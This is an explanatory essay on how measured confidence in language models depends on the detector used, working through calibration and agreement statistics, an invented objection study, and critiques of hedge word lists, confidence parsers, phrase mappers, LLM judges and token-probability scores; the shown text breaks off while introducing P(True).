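# Does a finding about a language model's confidence depend on how confidence was measured?

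## What it means to measure a model's confidence

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. These models write wrong answers about as fluently as right ones, so researchers try to measure how confident a model is in an answer. A good measure would let a system decline to answer when confidence is low, or pass a hard question to a stronger model. Researchers also use confidence scores to study the models themselves, for instance to test whether training makes them overconfident or whether a user's disagreement lowers their confidence.

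Researchers can't observe a model's confidence directly, so they infer it from what the model produces, using a rule that turns this output into a number. The rules differ even between studies with similar designs. *Room to Reconsider* (2026), in which a user challenges a model's multiple-choice answers, measures confidence as the probability that the model assigned to the letter it chose. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), which also puts models under pressure to revise their answers, uses the number that the model wrote in a field marked CONFIDENCE. It is therefore unclear whether either study's result would hold under the other's rule.

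### Property, signal, detector and finding

A sentence such as "the model became less confident" involves a property, a signal, a detector and a finding. The property is what the sentence describes, for instance how probable the model takes its answer to be. The signal is an observable trace of that property, such as a phrase or a probability. The detector is any rule or model that turns a saved output into a confidence score. The finding is a claim about behaviour based on those scores, and it usually compares two conditions.

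Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia with "Probably Canberra. Confidence: 80%." One researcher uses a parser that records the 80% as 0.80. Another uses a word list that gives "probably" a fixed value of 0.5, so the same reply gets two confidence scores 0.3 apart. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) criticises the use of such fixed word values in earlier work.

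Social scientists have dealt with this sort of problem for decades, because they also measure things they cannot observe, such as ideology. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a framework from social science that moves from a broad background concept to an explicit definition, then to instruments, and finally to the measurements they produce. In this framework, a detector is an instrument, and a property is a concept that has been explicitly defined. Distinguishing these levels lets people debate the definition separately from the instrument. Two researchers who disagree over whether a model lost confidence may disagree about what confidence is, or only about how to count hedges, and evidence that settles one dispute can leave the other unresolved. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes the same confusion between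 concept and measurement in capability testing, where researchers often report a benchmark score as if it were the capability.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) distinguishes a model's confidence, *c*, from any estimate of it that a researcher computes, *ĉ*. If the model has coherent beliefs, *c* is the probability they assign to an answer being correct. A strange value of *ĉ* could mean either that the beliefs are strange or that the estimate is bad.

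A test by Matta and colleagues shows how much a finding can depend on the measure of confidence. They used two-step questions, where getting the whole question right requires getting the second step right. A coherent model should therefore never be more confident in the whole question than in the second step when given the answer to the first. The model broke this rule on 31.0% of questions when they scored confidence by agreement among repeated answers, but on only 4.9% when they used output-based scores, a group that includes the model's own stated confidence. They don't take the lower rate as evidence that the model is more coherent, because output-based scores cluster so close to 1 that they leave little room for violations to show up.

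Studies draw on five main signals:

- Hedges are words or phrases that weaken commitment to a claim, such as "probably" or "I think".
- Stated confidence is a number or label that the model gives when someone asks how sure it is. The literature calls it verbalized confidence.
- Token probabilities are the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer as it generated them. A confidence score computed from them is a token score.
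- Sample agreement is how often repeated answers to one question agree. Semantic entropy is a version that groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are.
- Hidden states are the arrays of numbers that pass between a network's layers. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as whether the answer is right.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

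Most researchers use "confidence" to mean a model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way. Philosophers call such an estimate a credence. Whether language models have credences is an open question. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that they do but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that the usual techniques for measuring confidence might not track credences even if models have them.

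One of their reasons is that, in repeated sampling, how often a model repeats an answer depends partly on temperature, a user-chosen setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before each draw. A credence encoded in the model's weights should not change when a user changes that setting. Keeling and Street allow that the temperature used in training might be the natural choice, but they still see no account of how the distribution of answers would reliably reflect the credence. In practice, researchers therefore have no true value of the model's own estimate against which to check a detector. They can check it against whether the model's answers are correct, but a model can be sincerely wrong about its chances of being correct.

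"Confidence" can also mean how sure an answer sounds, which depends on the reader. Terranova and colleagues recruited ten people for each of seven languages and showed them model answers hedged in various ways. Each person gave a lower and an upper bound for the probability that the model seemed to assign to its answer being correct. The average interval for English was 0.23 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, and Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain expressions higher values than speakers of the other five languages did. There is probably no single correct value for a given hedge, so the researchers fit a distribution to each expression. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants instead judged how likely the answer itself was to be correct, and their judgements matched actual accuracy much less well than the model's own confidence did.

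The remaining meaning is readiness to act: whether the model will stand behind its answer when it has an alternative. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, test this by letting a model answer or abstain. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points and abstaining earns 0. A model whose probability of being right is *c* can expect *c* − (1 − *c*)λ points from answering, which is at least 0 when

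$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with λ = 9 it is 0.9. A model that puts its chances at 0.8 should therefore answer in one case and abstain in the other, although its estimate has not moved. Readiness to act combines an estimate with a threshold, and a change in either can change what the model does. (The models that Wang and colleagues tested almost never abstained, even under large penalties.)

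A given confidence signal doesn't seem to have a single meaning. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, note that there is no scientific consensus on what stated confidence represents, although it looks like a report of the model's own estimate. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, and only then offered them the choice to commit to the answer or abstain. The ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is mainly a sign of readiness to commit. If so, many studies meant to measure the model's estimate have measured something closer to this readiness.

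### Four statistics, on five answers

Researchers use a few statistics to compare confidence scores with correctness and with one another. The table gives five invented answers, each with two numerical scores and two yes-or-no verdicts on whether the answer contains a hedge. One verdict comes from a word list and the other from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score another model's output.

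| Answer | Correct? | Stated confidence | Token score | Word list: hedged? | LLM judge: hedged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 | 0.80 | no | no |
| B | yes | 0.90 | 0.99 | no | no |
| C | no | 0.85 | 0.60 | no | yes |
| D | yes | 0.70 | 0.70 | yes | yes |
| E | no | 0.40 | 0.30 | yes | yes |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures whether scores match accuracy. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

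$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

With two bins split at 0.5, answers A to D have a mean stated confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.10. Answer E is alone in the other bin, with a gap of 0.40. The ECE is 4/5 × 0.10 + 1/5 × 0.40 = 0.16, where lower is better and 0 is perfect. The result depends on the choice of bins. Five bins of equal width give 0.28 for the same answers.

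AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The three correct and two wrong answers make six such pairs. Stated confidence ranks the correct answer higher in all but one of them, D against C, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The token score ranks all six correctly, for an AUROC of 1. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. The same calculation works for any yes-or-no outcome, and Kumaran compares the AUROC for correctness with the AUROC for the later decision to commit. The AUROC for the decision was higher by a median of 0.13 for confidence ratings on a labelled scale, while the median difference for token probabilities was 0.02.

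A score can have a low ECE and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues give the extreme case, a score that always equals the model's overall accuracy. Three of the five answers in the table are correct, so this score is 0.60 for every answer. All five answers fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is 0. Every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5.

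Something like this happens with real detectors too. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested a small Llama model on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.124 and a token score had 0.122, which is practically the same. Their AUROCs were 0.573 and 0.836. The averages help to explain how the ECEs came out level. Stated confidence averaged 97.6% where 86.8% of answers were correct, while the token score averaged 78.0% where 89.0% were correct. One detector overshot by about 11 points and the other undershot by about 11, and ECE ignores the direction of the gap. (The two rows cover 638 and 310 questions, so the match is imperfect, but I would not expect that to produce a difference of 0.26 in AUROC.)

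Halving every token score in the table produces the opposite failure. The AUROC stays at 1, because it depends only on the order of the scores, but the halved scores are far below the model's accuracy.

Spearman correlation compares two detectors with each other and leaves correctness out. It ranks the answers under each detector and measures how well the ranks line up, from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. With no ties the formula is

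$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where *d* is the difference between an answer's two ranks. Stated confidence ranks the answers A, B, C, D, E and the token score ranks them B, A, D, C, E. Four answers differ by one rank, so the squared differences sum to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Two detectors can have a high Spearman correlation and still give different values, so *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats association, closeness in value and calibration as separate questions. The detectors can also support different findings. Suppose one detector scores two answers 0.5 and 0.5 in one condition, and two answers 0.2 and 0.9 in another. Its mean rises from 0.50 to 0.55. A second detector gives the same scores, except that the 0.9 is a 0.6. It ranks the four answers in the same order, so ρ = 1, but its mean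 falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

Cohen's kappa does a similar job for detectors that assign categories. Plain percentage agreement is misleading there, because two detectors will sometimes agree by luck. Kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula as

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. The word list and the LLM judge agree on four of the five answers, so *P*ₒ = 0.8. The word list flags 2/5 of the answers and the judge flags 3/5, so chance alone would make them agree with probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Kappa is 0.32/0.52, or 0.62. The correction matters most when hedges are rare. If two detectors each flag one answer in twenty, and they flag different ones, they agree on 90% of answers and kappa is about −0.05.

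### An invented study of objections

Later sections return to the following invented study. Researchers ask a model 200 short factual questions, each under two conditions. In the neutral condition, the model answers the question. In the objection condition, the model answers the same question in a fresh conversation, the user replies "I don't think that's right", and the model answers again. The researchers score the neutral answer and the second answer from the objection condition. Each scored answer is a sentence or two long and ends with a confidence number from 0 to 100, which the prompt asks for. The researchers save the text and token probabilities of all 400 scored answers, and they write that "confidence falls after an objection".

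The quantity behind this claim is a contrast, the difference in mean score between the two conditions:

$$\Delta_D=\frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200}\bigl[D(\text{objection}_i)-D(\text{neutral}_i)\bigr]$$

*D* is the detector. The claim that Δ is negative leaves out the subscript, so it doesn't yet specify a number. The same 400 replies yield one Δ for the parser that reads the confidence line, another for a word list and another for the token probabilities, and these need not have the same sign.

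Without the subscript, it is also unclear which answer the score belongs to. Suppose the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 in the neutral condition and, after the objection, switches to Sydney with a probability of 0.8. Its confidence in whichever answer it gave has fallen by 0.1, but its confidence in Canberra has fallen by at least 0.7, because Canberra's probability can now be at most 0.2. Both are reasonable to measure. *Geometric Parrots* reports the score for the second answer, and by that measure no model's mean confidence moved by more than 0.079 in any condition, even where many answers changed.

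The claim is also ambiguous about what confidence means. The researchers might mean that the model now gives its answer a lower probability of being right, that its reply is worded less confidently, or that it has become more likely to abandon its answer. Counting how often the model changes its answer would help measure the last of these, but it is a poor substitute for the model's own estimate. In *Room to Reconsider*, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had given a probability of at least 0.9.

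A complete version of the claim might read, "The number our parser takes from the confidence line is lower, on average, when the model answers after an objection than when it answers the same question without one."

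## Detectors that read the words of an answer

Word lists, LLM judges, parsers that read a confidence line, and mappers that turn phrases into probabilities all need only the text of a reply. Researchers can therefore apply them to saved outputs from any model, including one whose provider never released its token probabilities.

### Hedge word lists

A hedge word list pairs a set of words with a rule for turning matches into a score. For example, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measure how firmly models explain their verdicts on everyday moral conflicts. They count confidence markers such as "clearly" and "definitely", subtract uncertainty markers such as "perhaps" and "seems", and scale the difference to the length of the text:

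$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{confidence markers}-\text{uncertainty markers}}{\text{words}}$$

The program needs a rule for what counts as a match. If it searches for the letters "clear", it will also find them inside "unclear". Matching whole words avoids this, but the same word can have a meaning unrelated to confidence. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) applied a word list to interviews with public figures, and the list counted the "certain" in "a certain body" as a sign of certainty.

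A language model can also be used to find hedges, instead of a fixed list of words. Liu and Cohan (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They labelled 300 samples by hand and found that the model had missed no hedges and that 97% of its extractions were correct. In one of their examples, though, it extracted "often" from "Colder oceans are often more hostile to algae and cytoplankton". "Often" describes how frequently something happens, and doesn't necessarily weaken the speaker's commitment to the claim.

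Negation causes more trouble. A simple remedy is a negation window: if "not" or "never" occurs within, say, three words before a marker, the program reverses the marker's sign. The size of the window matters. One of the speakers in Chen's interviews says "never absolutely totally confident", and a window of two words reaches "absolutely" but not "confident". A wider window makes the opposite mistake. In "No, it is definitely Canberra", a window of three words reverses "definitely" and records doubt where there is none. Models probably open with "No" more often after a user has objected, so in the invented study of objections this error would fall mostly on one condition. (Chen's list reverses negated words for good and bad things, such as "not stable", but has no such rule for words of certainty.)

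Researchers divide by length to make long and short replies comparable, but the score then also depends on how many other words a reply contains. By the formula above, "Probably Canberra" scores −50 and "The capital of Australia is probably Canberra" scores −14, although the hedge is the same. If a model opens its second answer with two sentences of thanks, its hedging rate falls even if it hedges just as much. Counting the share of sentences that contain a hedge has the same weakness. For short answers, it may be better to score only the sentence that states the answer, but then an extractor has to find that sentence.

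### Parsers for stated confidence

Detectors need rules even to read a confidence stated as a number. The parser in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) looks first for a percentage ("75%" or "75 percent"), then for a decimal ("0.75"), then for a phrase such as "75 out of 100". If it finds nothing usable, it records a missing value and leaves the answer out of the calibration results.

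Even these rules don't cover "8/10" or a bare "80", the format requested in the invented study. Karmakar and Chatterjee also write that the parser takes the first valid value, but elsewhere that it rejects replies with several values. So it is unclear how the parser would handle "I was 90% sure, but now I'd say 60%", a natural reply to an objection.

Their audit covers open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and its main results on confidence come from five of them. Each model answered 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, under five task prompts, and was then asked separately for its confidence. The table shows the share of Mistral-7B's replies that the parser could read, excluding the prompt that changed the answer format.

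| Benchmark | Plain instruction | Instruction first | Three worked examples | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.002 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.988 |
| MNLI (inference between sentences) | 0.046 | 0.346 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.006 | 0.366 | 0.866 | 0.994 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.206 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-choice exam questions) | 0.424 | 0.996 | 0.286 | 0.952 |

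The request for a confidence number stayed the same, but changing the task prompt before it raised the parse rate on SST-2 from 1 reply in 500 to 494 in 500. The average over the whole table is 0.66, which doesn't show that one prompt failed almost completely. One possible cause is the limit of eight tokens on each confidence reply, which leaves little room for a number if the model begins with a sentence. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, the five rates in the first column rose to between 0.10 and 0.78, still below the 0.80 they require before using a set of replies to measure calibration.

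The way a parser handles missing numbers can change the size of a finding. Suppose that stated confidence in the invented study averages 0.85 in the neutral condition. After an objection, 160 replies have a readable number, with a mean of 0.80, and 40 have none. Confidence falls by 0.05 if the parser drops those 40 replies and by 0.21 if it records them as 0. Neither method is safe, because a model may be most likely to omit the number when it has just changed its answer.

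Even when a model's stated confidence can be parsed, it can be far too high. On MMLU-Pro, the five main models answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly, but their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points above the token score for the same answers. Moving the minimum parse rate between 0.70 and 0.90 changed no model's overconfidence by more than 2 points. All five models were still overconfident when asked for a percentage, although Llama-3.2-3B's overconfidence fell from 60 to 32 points. Only one task prompt produced enough readable replies to calculate the 32-point figure. On the four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as the token score, or better.

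Calibration also depends on the extractor that finds the answer itself. Karmakar and Chatterjee first used a scorer that marked a reply correct only if the reply, or its last line, began with the right letter. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge, replies opened with words like "Let" and "First", and measured accuracy fell to between 10% and 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A rule that searched the same saved replies for a standalone letter put accuracy at 47% to 71%. Such errors make a model look overconfident even if the parser extracts every confidence number correctly.

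### Mappers from phrases to probabilities

Outside experiments, most replies contain no confidence number, so some researchers convert a reply's wording into a probability. Terranova and colleagues based their conversion on how people read hedged answers. They had GPT-5 mini write answers at several levels of confidence in seven languages and selected 80 per language, 560 in total. Raters gave the lower and upper bounds described earlier for each answer, which left 7 to 10 intervals per answer after exclusions.

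Terranova and colleagues removed raters who gave a lower bound under 40% to an expression of high certainty, or an upper bound over 60% to an expression of low certainty. This excludes careless raters, but it may also exclude people who sincerely interpret these expressions differently, so the true disagreement could be wider than the remaining ratings show.

For each expression they fitted a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose two parameters, α and β, set its centre and spread. If *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the curve and rater *i* gave the interval from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ, the fit chooses α and β to maximise

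$$\sum_i \log\bigl[F(u_i)-F(l_i)\bigr].$$

Each term is the log of the probability that the curve places inside one rater's interval. Suppose one rater gives 0.5 to 0.8 and another gives 0.6 to 0.9. A narrow curve between 0.6 and 0.8 places almost all its probability inside both intervals, and narrowing it further doesn't lower either term. The fitted spread therefore reflects disagreement between raters more than the vagueness each rater reported.

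A mapper has to extend these ratings to wording that nobody has rated. Terranova and colleagues compared three designs. Their similarity mapper turns a new sentence into a vector, finds the rated sentences with the most similar vectors (usually seven), and takes a weighted average of their values. Each rated sentence's weight is proportional to exp(*s*/0.03), where *s* is its similarity to the new sentence, so a sentence that scores 0.03 higher in similarity gets about 2.7 times the weight. The encoder mapper is a small multilingual language model trained to output a mean and a spread, and the LLM mapper is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to write the same two numbers.

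On held-out expressions, the average error in the predicted mean was 0.075 for the similarity mapper, 0.152 for the encoder and 0.183 for the LLM. The researchers suggest that the simplest design did best because the dataset is small and hedges draw on a limited vocabulary. With an error of 0.075, the mapper can distinguish "almost certainly" from "perhaps", but that error is nearly as large as the largest change in mean confidence in *Geometric Parrots*, which was 0.079. Random errors of this size would largely average out over 200 answers, but an error tied to a phrase that appears mainly in one condition would not.

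Some phrases have no single right value for a mapper to find. For 11.4% of the expressions, the raters' intervals did not form a continuous range. In English, one unusual rater accounted for most of these cases, but raters really were split over "I guess d" and "There's a chance this is correct". Japanese raters split over double hedges, such as one that translates as "I can't assert it, but it may be a".

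### LLM judges of decisiveness

An LLM judge reads the whole sentence, so in principle it can handle negation and context. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to score decisiveness, meaning how firmly a reply commits to its claims. Scores run from 0, for hesitant language, to 1, for language that leaves no room for doubt. The prompt includes an instruction to pay special attention to hedges, rankings of several pairs of hedges, and eleven rated examples, such as a sentence with "probably" rated 0.689 and one with "about even" rated 0.506.

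Some of the examples could mislead the judge. In one, there is "little chance that anyone other than" a named novelist directed a film. The sentence expresses near-certainty that the novelist did, yet its rating is 0.129, roughly what people assign to "little chance" on its own. The prompt also gives 1.0 to refusals, including "There is not enough information". If a model in the invented study gave up after an objection, this judge would record a rise in decisiveness. (Liu and Cohan, who reuse the prompt, exclude refusals when they compare decisiveness with the model's own confidence across a dataset.)

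Liu and colleagues tried seven judge models and several prompts before settling on this combination. In one test, they added hedges to 300 short answers and compared the judge's scores with the average ratings people had given those hedges in an earlier survey. The correlation was 0.665, up from 0.210 for a scoring setup from previous work. In another test, on 800 texts that people had rated for decisiveness, the correlation was 0.680, which means the judge's scores account for only about 46% of the variation in human ratings. The researchers chose the combination using these same ratings, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new text.

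Liu and Cohan repeated the second test with eight judges and got correlations from 0.514 to 0.680. Gemini 2.0 Flash again had the highest, ahead of the newer Gemini 3 Flash at 0.617. The prompt may suit the older model, since Liu and colleagues chose that prompt and model together, although Liu and Cohan report that other prompts made little difference.

They also had the judge score 1,760 sentences, 110 for each of 16 hedges, and compared its average score for each hedge with the median human reading. The largest gap was 0.08, for "probably not". The judge wasn't just copying from its prompt, which contains eleven of the hedges, five of them in rated examples. On the five hedges that aren't in the prompt, the largest gap was only 0.04. The averages hide errors on single sentences, and the correlations in the other tests suggest those errors are considerable.

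The comparison also casts doubt on whether the judge measures firmness, as its prompt asks. Its average score for "almost no chance" was 0.03, which is a sensible probability for the event, but a speaker who uses that phrase is very sure that the event won't happen. If a model moved from "It may be Sydney" to "There is almost no chance that it is Sydney", its score would fall even though it had become more decisive.

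### Four replies, four detectors

The table applies each detector to four short replies about the capital of Australia. The word list counts "never", "absolutely" and "certain" as confidence markers and "may" and "probably" as hedges, without checking for nearby negation. Its score is the number of confidence markers minus the number of hedges. Readers can work out the word-list and parser columns by hand. The other two columns are predictions based on how the mapper and judge work.

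| Reply | Word list | Parser | Similarity mapper | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably Canberra. Confidence: 80%." | −1 | 0.80 | fairly high | fairly high |
| "I am never absolutely certain, but I would say Canberra." | +3 | missing | low or middling | middling |
| "I may have been unclear. The capital is Canberra." | −1 | missing | too low | too low on average |
| "There is little chance that it is anywhere but Canberra." | 0 | missing | too low | too low |

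The second reply gets the highest confidence score from the word list, because the list counts "never" as one of three confidence markers even though it negates the other two. If "never" instead reverses any marker within three words of it, the score changes from +3 to −2. The new score has the right sign but may exaggerate the doubt, since a person who is never absolutely certain can still be fairly sure. The mapper may exaggerate it too, if the closest rated sentences are similar to "I'm not certain".

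In the polite reply, "may" concerns how the model expressed itself earlier, and the answer contains no doubt. The word list can't distinguish this "may" from one that expresses doubt about the answer. The mapper always finds some nearest neighbours, so it returns a probability even for a sentence that doesn't express any level of confidence in an answer. Liu and Cohan's judge scores each sentence separately and would probably rate the first as hesitant and the second as decisive, so the average would still be too low. A model is much more likely to apologise for being unclear after an objection than before one, so these detectors could all report the same false loss of confidence.

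The last reply expresses near-certainty without using any word on the list. Adding "little chance" to the list as a hedge would increase the error by pushing the score below zero. The judge's prompt includes almost the same construction with a rating of 0.129, so the judge is likely to give the reply a low score too.

### A word list and a classifier on the same interviews

Errors like these may have produced an entire finding in Chen's study. The speakers are human, but the study applies two detectors to the same saved text. That text comes from 85 YouTube interviews with the investor Ray Dalio, the fund manager Cathie Wood, the economist Kenneth Rogoff and the geopolitical analyst Peter Zeihan. After an LLM removed the interviewers' words, 32,625 sentences remained.

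Chen tested whether people sound more certain in months when they talk more negatively. Chen counted the words each month that appeared on a negative list (such as "crisis" and "debt"), an emphatic list ("absolutely", "never", "everyone") and a hedging list ("maybe", "could", "risk"). An LLM classifier then labelled every sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and as emphatic, hedged or neutral. The table gives the correlations across months.

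| Speaker | Months | Negative and emphatic: word list | Negative and emphatic: classifier | Negative and hedged: word list | Negative and hedged: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalio | 21 | 0.851 | 0.206 | 0.868 | 0.296 |
| Wood | 14 | 0.725 | −0.514 | 0.797 | 0.679 |
| Rogoff | 10 | 0.917 | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.875 |
| Zeihan | 12 | 0.932 | −0.223 | 0.883 | 0.722 |

With Chen's word list, all four speakers are more emphatic when they are more negative. Two established word lists from other researchers gave correlations between 0.628 and 0.973, so this result doesn't depend on Chen's choice of words. But none of the speakers shows a significant link when the classifier is used, and two of the correlations are negative.

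Chen attributes the difference to misreadings. The classifier labelled 135 of 547 Dalio sentences containing an emphatic keyword as hedged and 88 as neutral, so the detectors disagreed on 40.8% of them. Chen says these misreadings cluster in negative talk because Dalio's gloomiest passages are also the most abstract, and emphatic words are common in discussions of serious subjects anyway.

The individual examples are convincing, but Chen does not count the misreadings in negative and other passages. If misreadings were spread evenly across the two groups, they would mostly add noise and weaken the correlation. Some of the 223 disagreements may not be misreadings, because a sentence with both "certain" and "maybe" counts towards both keyword scores, while the classifier assigns it only one label.

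The formula for the keyword scores suggests another explanation. Chen multiplies the month's keyword count by 30,000 and divides by the average length of an interview in characters. With *N* interviews and *L* characters in total, the average length is *L*/*N*, so

$$\text{score}=\frac{30{,}000\times\text{count}}{L/N}=N\times\frac{30{,}000\times\text{count}}{L}.$$

The last fraction is the keyword rate per 30,000 characters, and the score is that rate multiplied by the number of interviews. Suppose Dalio uses 10 negative and 5 emphatic words per 30,000 characters every month. A month with one interview scores 10 and 5, while a month with five interviews scores 50 and 25. The two scores rise together although Dalio's way of speaking hasn't changed. The number of interviews did vary, reaching five in January 2026.

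This could produce a large correlation. If the number of interviews and the two keyword rates all vary independently, the expected correlation between the scores is roughly

$$r=\frac{v^2}{v^2+(1+v^2)c^2},$$

where *v* is the standard deviation of the number of interviews divided by its mean, and *c* is the same ratio for each keyword rate. With *v* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.3, *r* is 0.75, even though the rates themselves are unrelated.

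The classifier's scores are shares of the month's sentences, so they are not multiplied by the number of interviews. As printed, the comparison therefore changes both the detector and the normalisation. The word-list results fit a shared multiplier fairly well. For every speaker, keyword hedging rises with negativity about as strongly as keyword certainty does, as one would expect if the number of interviews pushed all the scores up together.

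This isn't conclusive, though. Zeihan gave 16 interviews over 12 months, so at least eight of those months had only one, which limits how much the multiplier could vary. A few months with several interviews could still dominate a correlation based on 12 points, but checking this requires the number of interviews in each month. The printed formula may also differ from the program that Chen ran. If the program divided by total length, there is no problem.

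The small number of months also limits the conclusions. If the months are independent, the 95% confidence interval for Dalio's classifier correlation runs from about −0.25 to 0.59, while the interval for the keyword correlation starts at about 0.66, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The reversals are much weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.060 for Wood and 0.487 for Zeihan.

Chen also concludes that negative talk goes with hedging, but the link seems to depend on counting by month. To check the classifier, Chen had it and GPT-5.4 label the same ten samples of 100 sentences. Across individual sentences, the average correlation between negative and hedged labels was about 0.01 for both models. Between negative and emphatic labels, it was 0.18 for the original classifier and 0.12 for GPT-5.4. Negative sentences were therefore, if anything, slightly more emphatic under both models,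 though Chen takes the agreement between them as support for the monthly result. A speaker can use more negative sentences and more hedged sentences in the same month without hedging the negative ones.

The saved counts and labels would be enough to separate the detector's effect from the normalisation's. A researcher could divide the keyword counts by total length and, separately, multiply the classifier's shares by the number of interviews. If the keyword correlations fall sharply after the first change, or the classifier's correlations rise sharply towards 0.9 after the second, the normalisation probably accounts for much of the difference. If neither happens, Chen's explanation becomes much more likely.

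## Confidence from token probabilities, repeated samples and hidden states

A model can write "Canberra" with no hedge or confidence number even if it gave "Sydney" almost the same probability. A detector that reads only the reply will miss this uncertainty. Token probabilities, repeated answers to the same question, or the model's hidden states can reveal it, but an ordinary transcript contains none of these.

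### Token scores

At each step of an answer, a language model gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the text so far. If the tokens of an answer had the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the sequence likelihood is the probability of the whole answer:

$$L=p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_n$$

Each extra token can only lower *L*, so a long answer tends to score lower than a short one with the same meaning. Researchers often correct for this with the length-normalised likelihood, *L*^(1/*n*), which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A third measure is *p*₁, the probability of the first token. The table applies all three measures to invented answers to three different questions.

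| Answer | Token probabilities | Sequence likelihood | Length-normalised | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | Can 0.60, ber 0.90, ra 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "Paris" | Paris 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "John Adams" | John 0.90, Adams 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

For "Canberra", the product is 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.513, and its cube root is 0.80. Each score ranks a different answer first. "Canberra" ranks first on the length-normalised score because few capitals begin with "Can", so the last two tokens have high probabilities that raise the average. "John Adams" ranks first on the first-token score because several presidents were called John, so the model's uncertainty appears only in the probability of the surname.

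Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, also use the lowest token probability in the answer, which would be 0.60, 0.70 and 0.50 here. They compared it with the length-normalised score on Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers to six sets of questions. The lowest probability detected wrong answers better on four sets, and the length-normalised score did better on the two sets of maths problems.

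The first-token probability is most common in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. Karmakar and Chatterjee use both the letter's plain probability and a normalised score, which divides that probability by the total for all the answer letters. If a model gives 0.30 to "B", 0.10 to the other letters combined and 0.60 to words such as "The", the plain score is 0.30 and the normalised score is 0.75. If a user's objection makes the model more likely to open with an apology, the plain score falls even if the letters' relative probabilities haven't changed. Neither score gives the probability of the final answer when the model reasons before answering.

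Some researchers rescale token scores, which can hide an effect completely. Hobelsberger and colleagues did this to the token scores quoted earlier. They start from *U* = −log *L*, cap it at *q*, the 98th percentile of the dataset, and compute

$$\text{score}=1-\frac{U-U_{\min}}{q-U_{\min}}.$$

Rescaling always assigns 1 to the most probable answer in the dataset and 0 to the least probable answers, whatever their actual probabilities. Suppose an objection raised *U* by the same amount for every answer in the invented study. If the researchers rescaled the two conditions separately, the contrast between them would be exactly 0, so they would need to pool the conditions before rescaling.

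P(True) uses token probabilities in another way. The researcher shows the model a question and its own proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and computes

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"})+p(\text{"False"})}.$$

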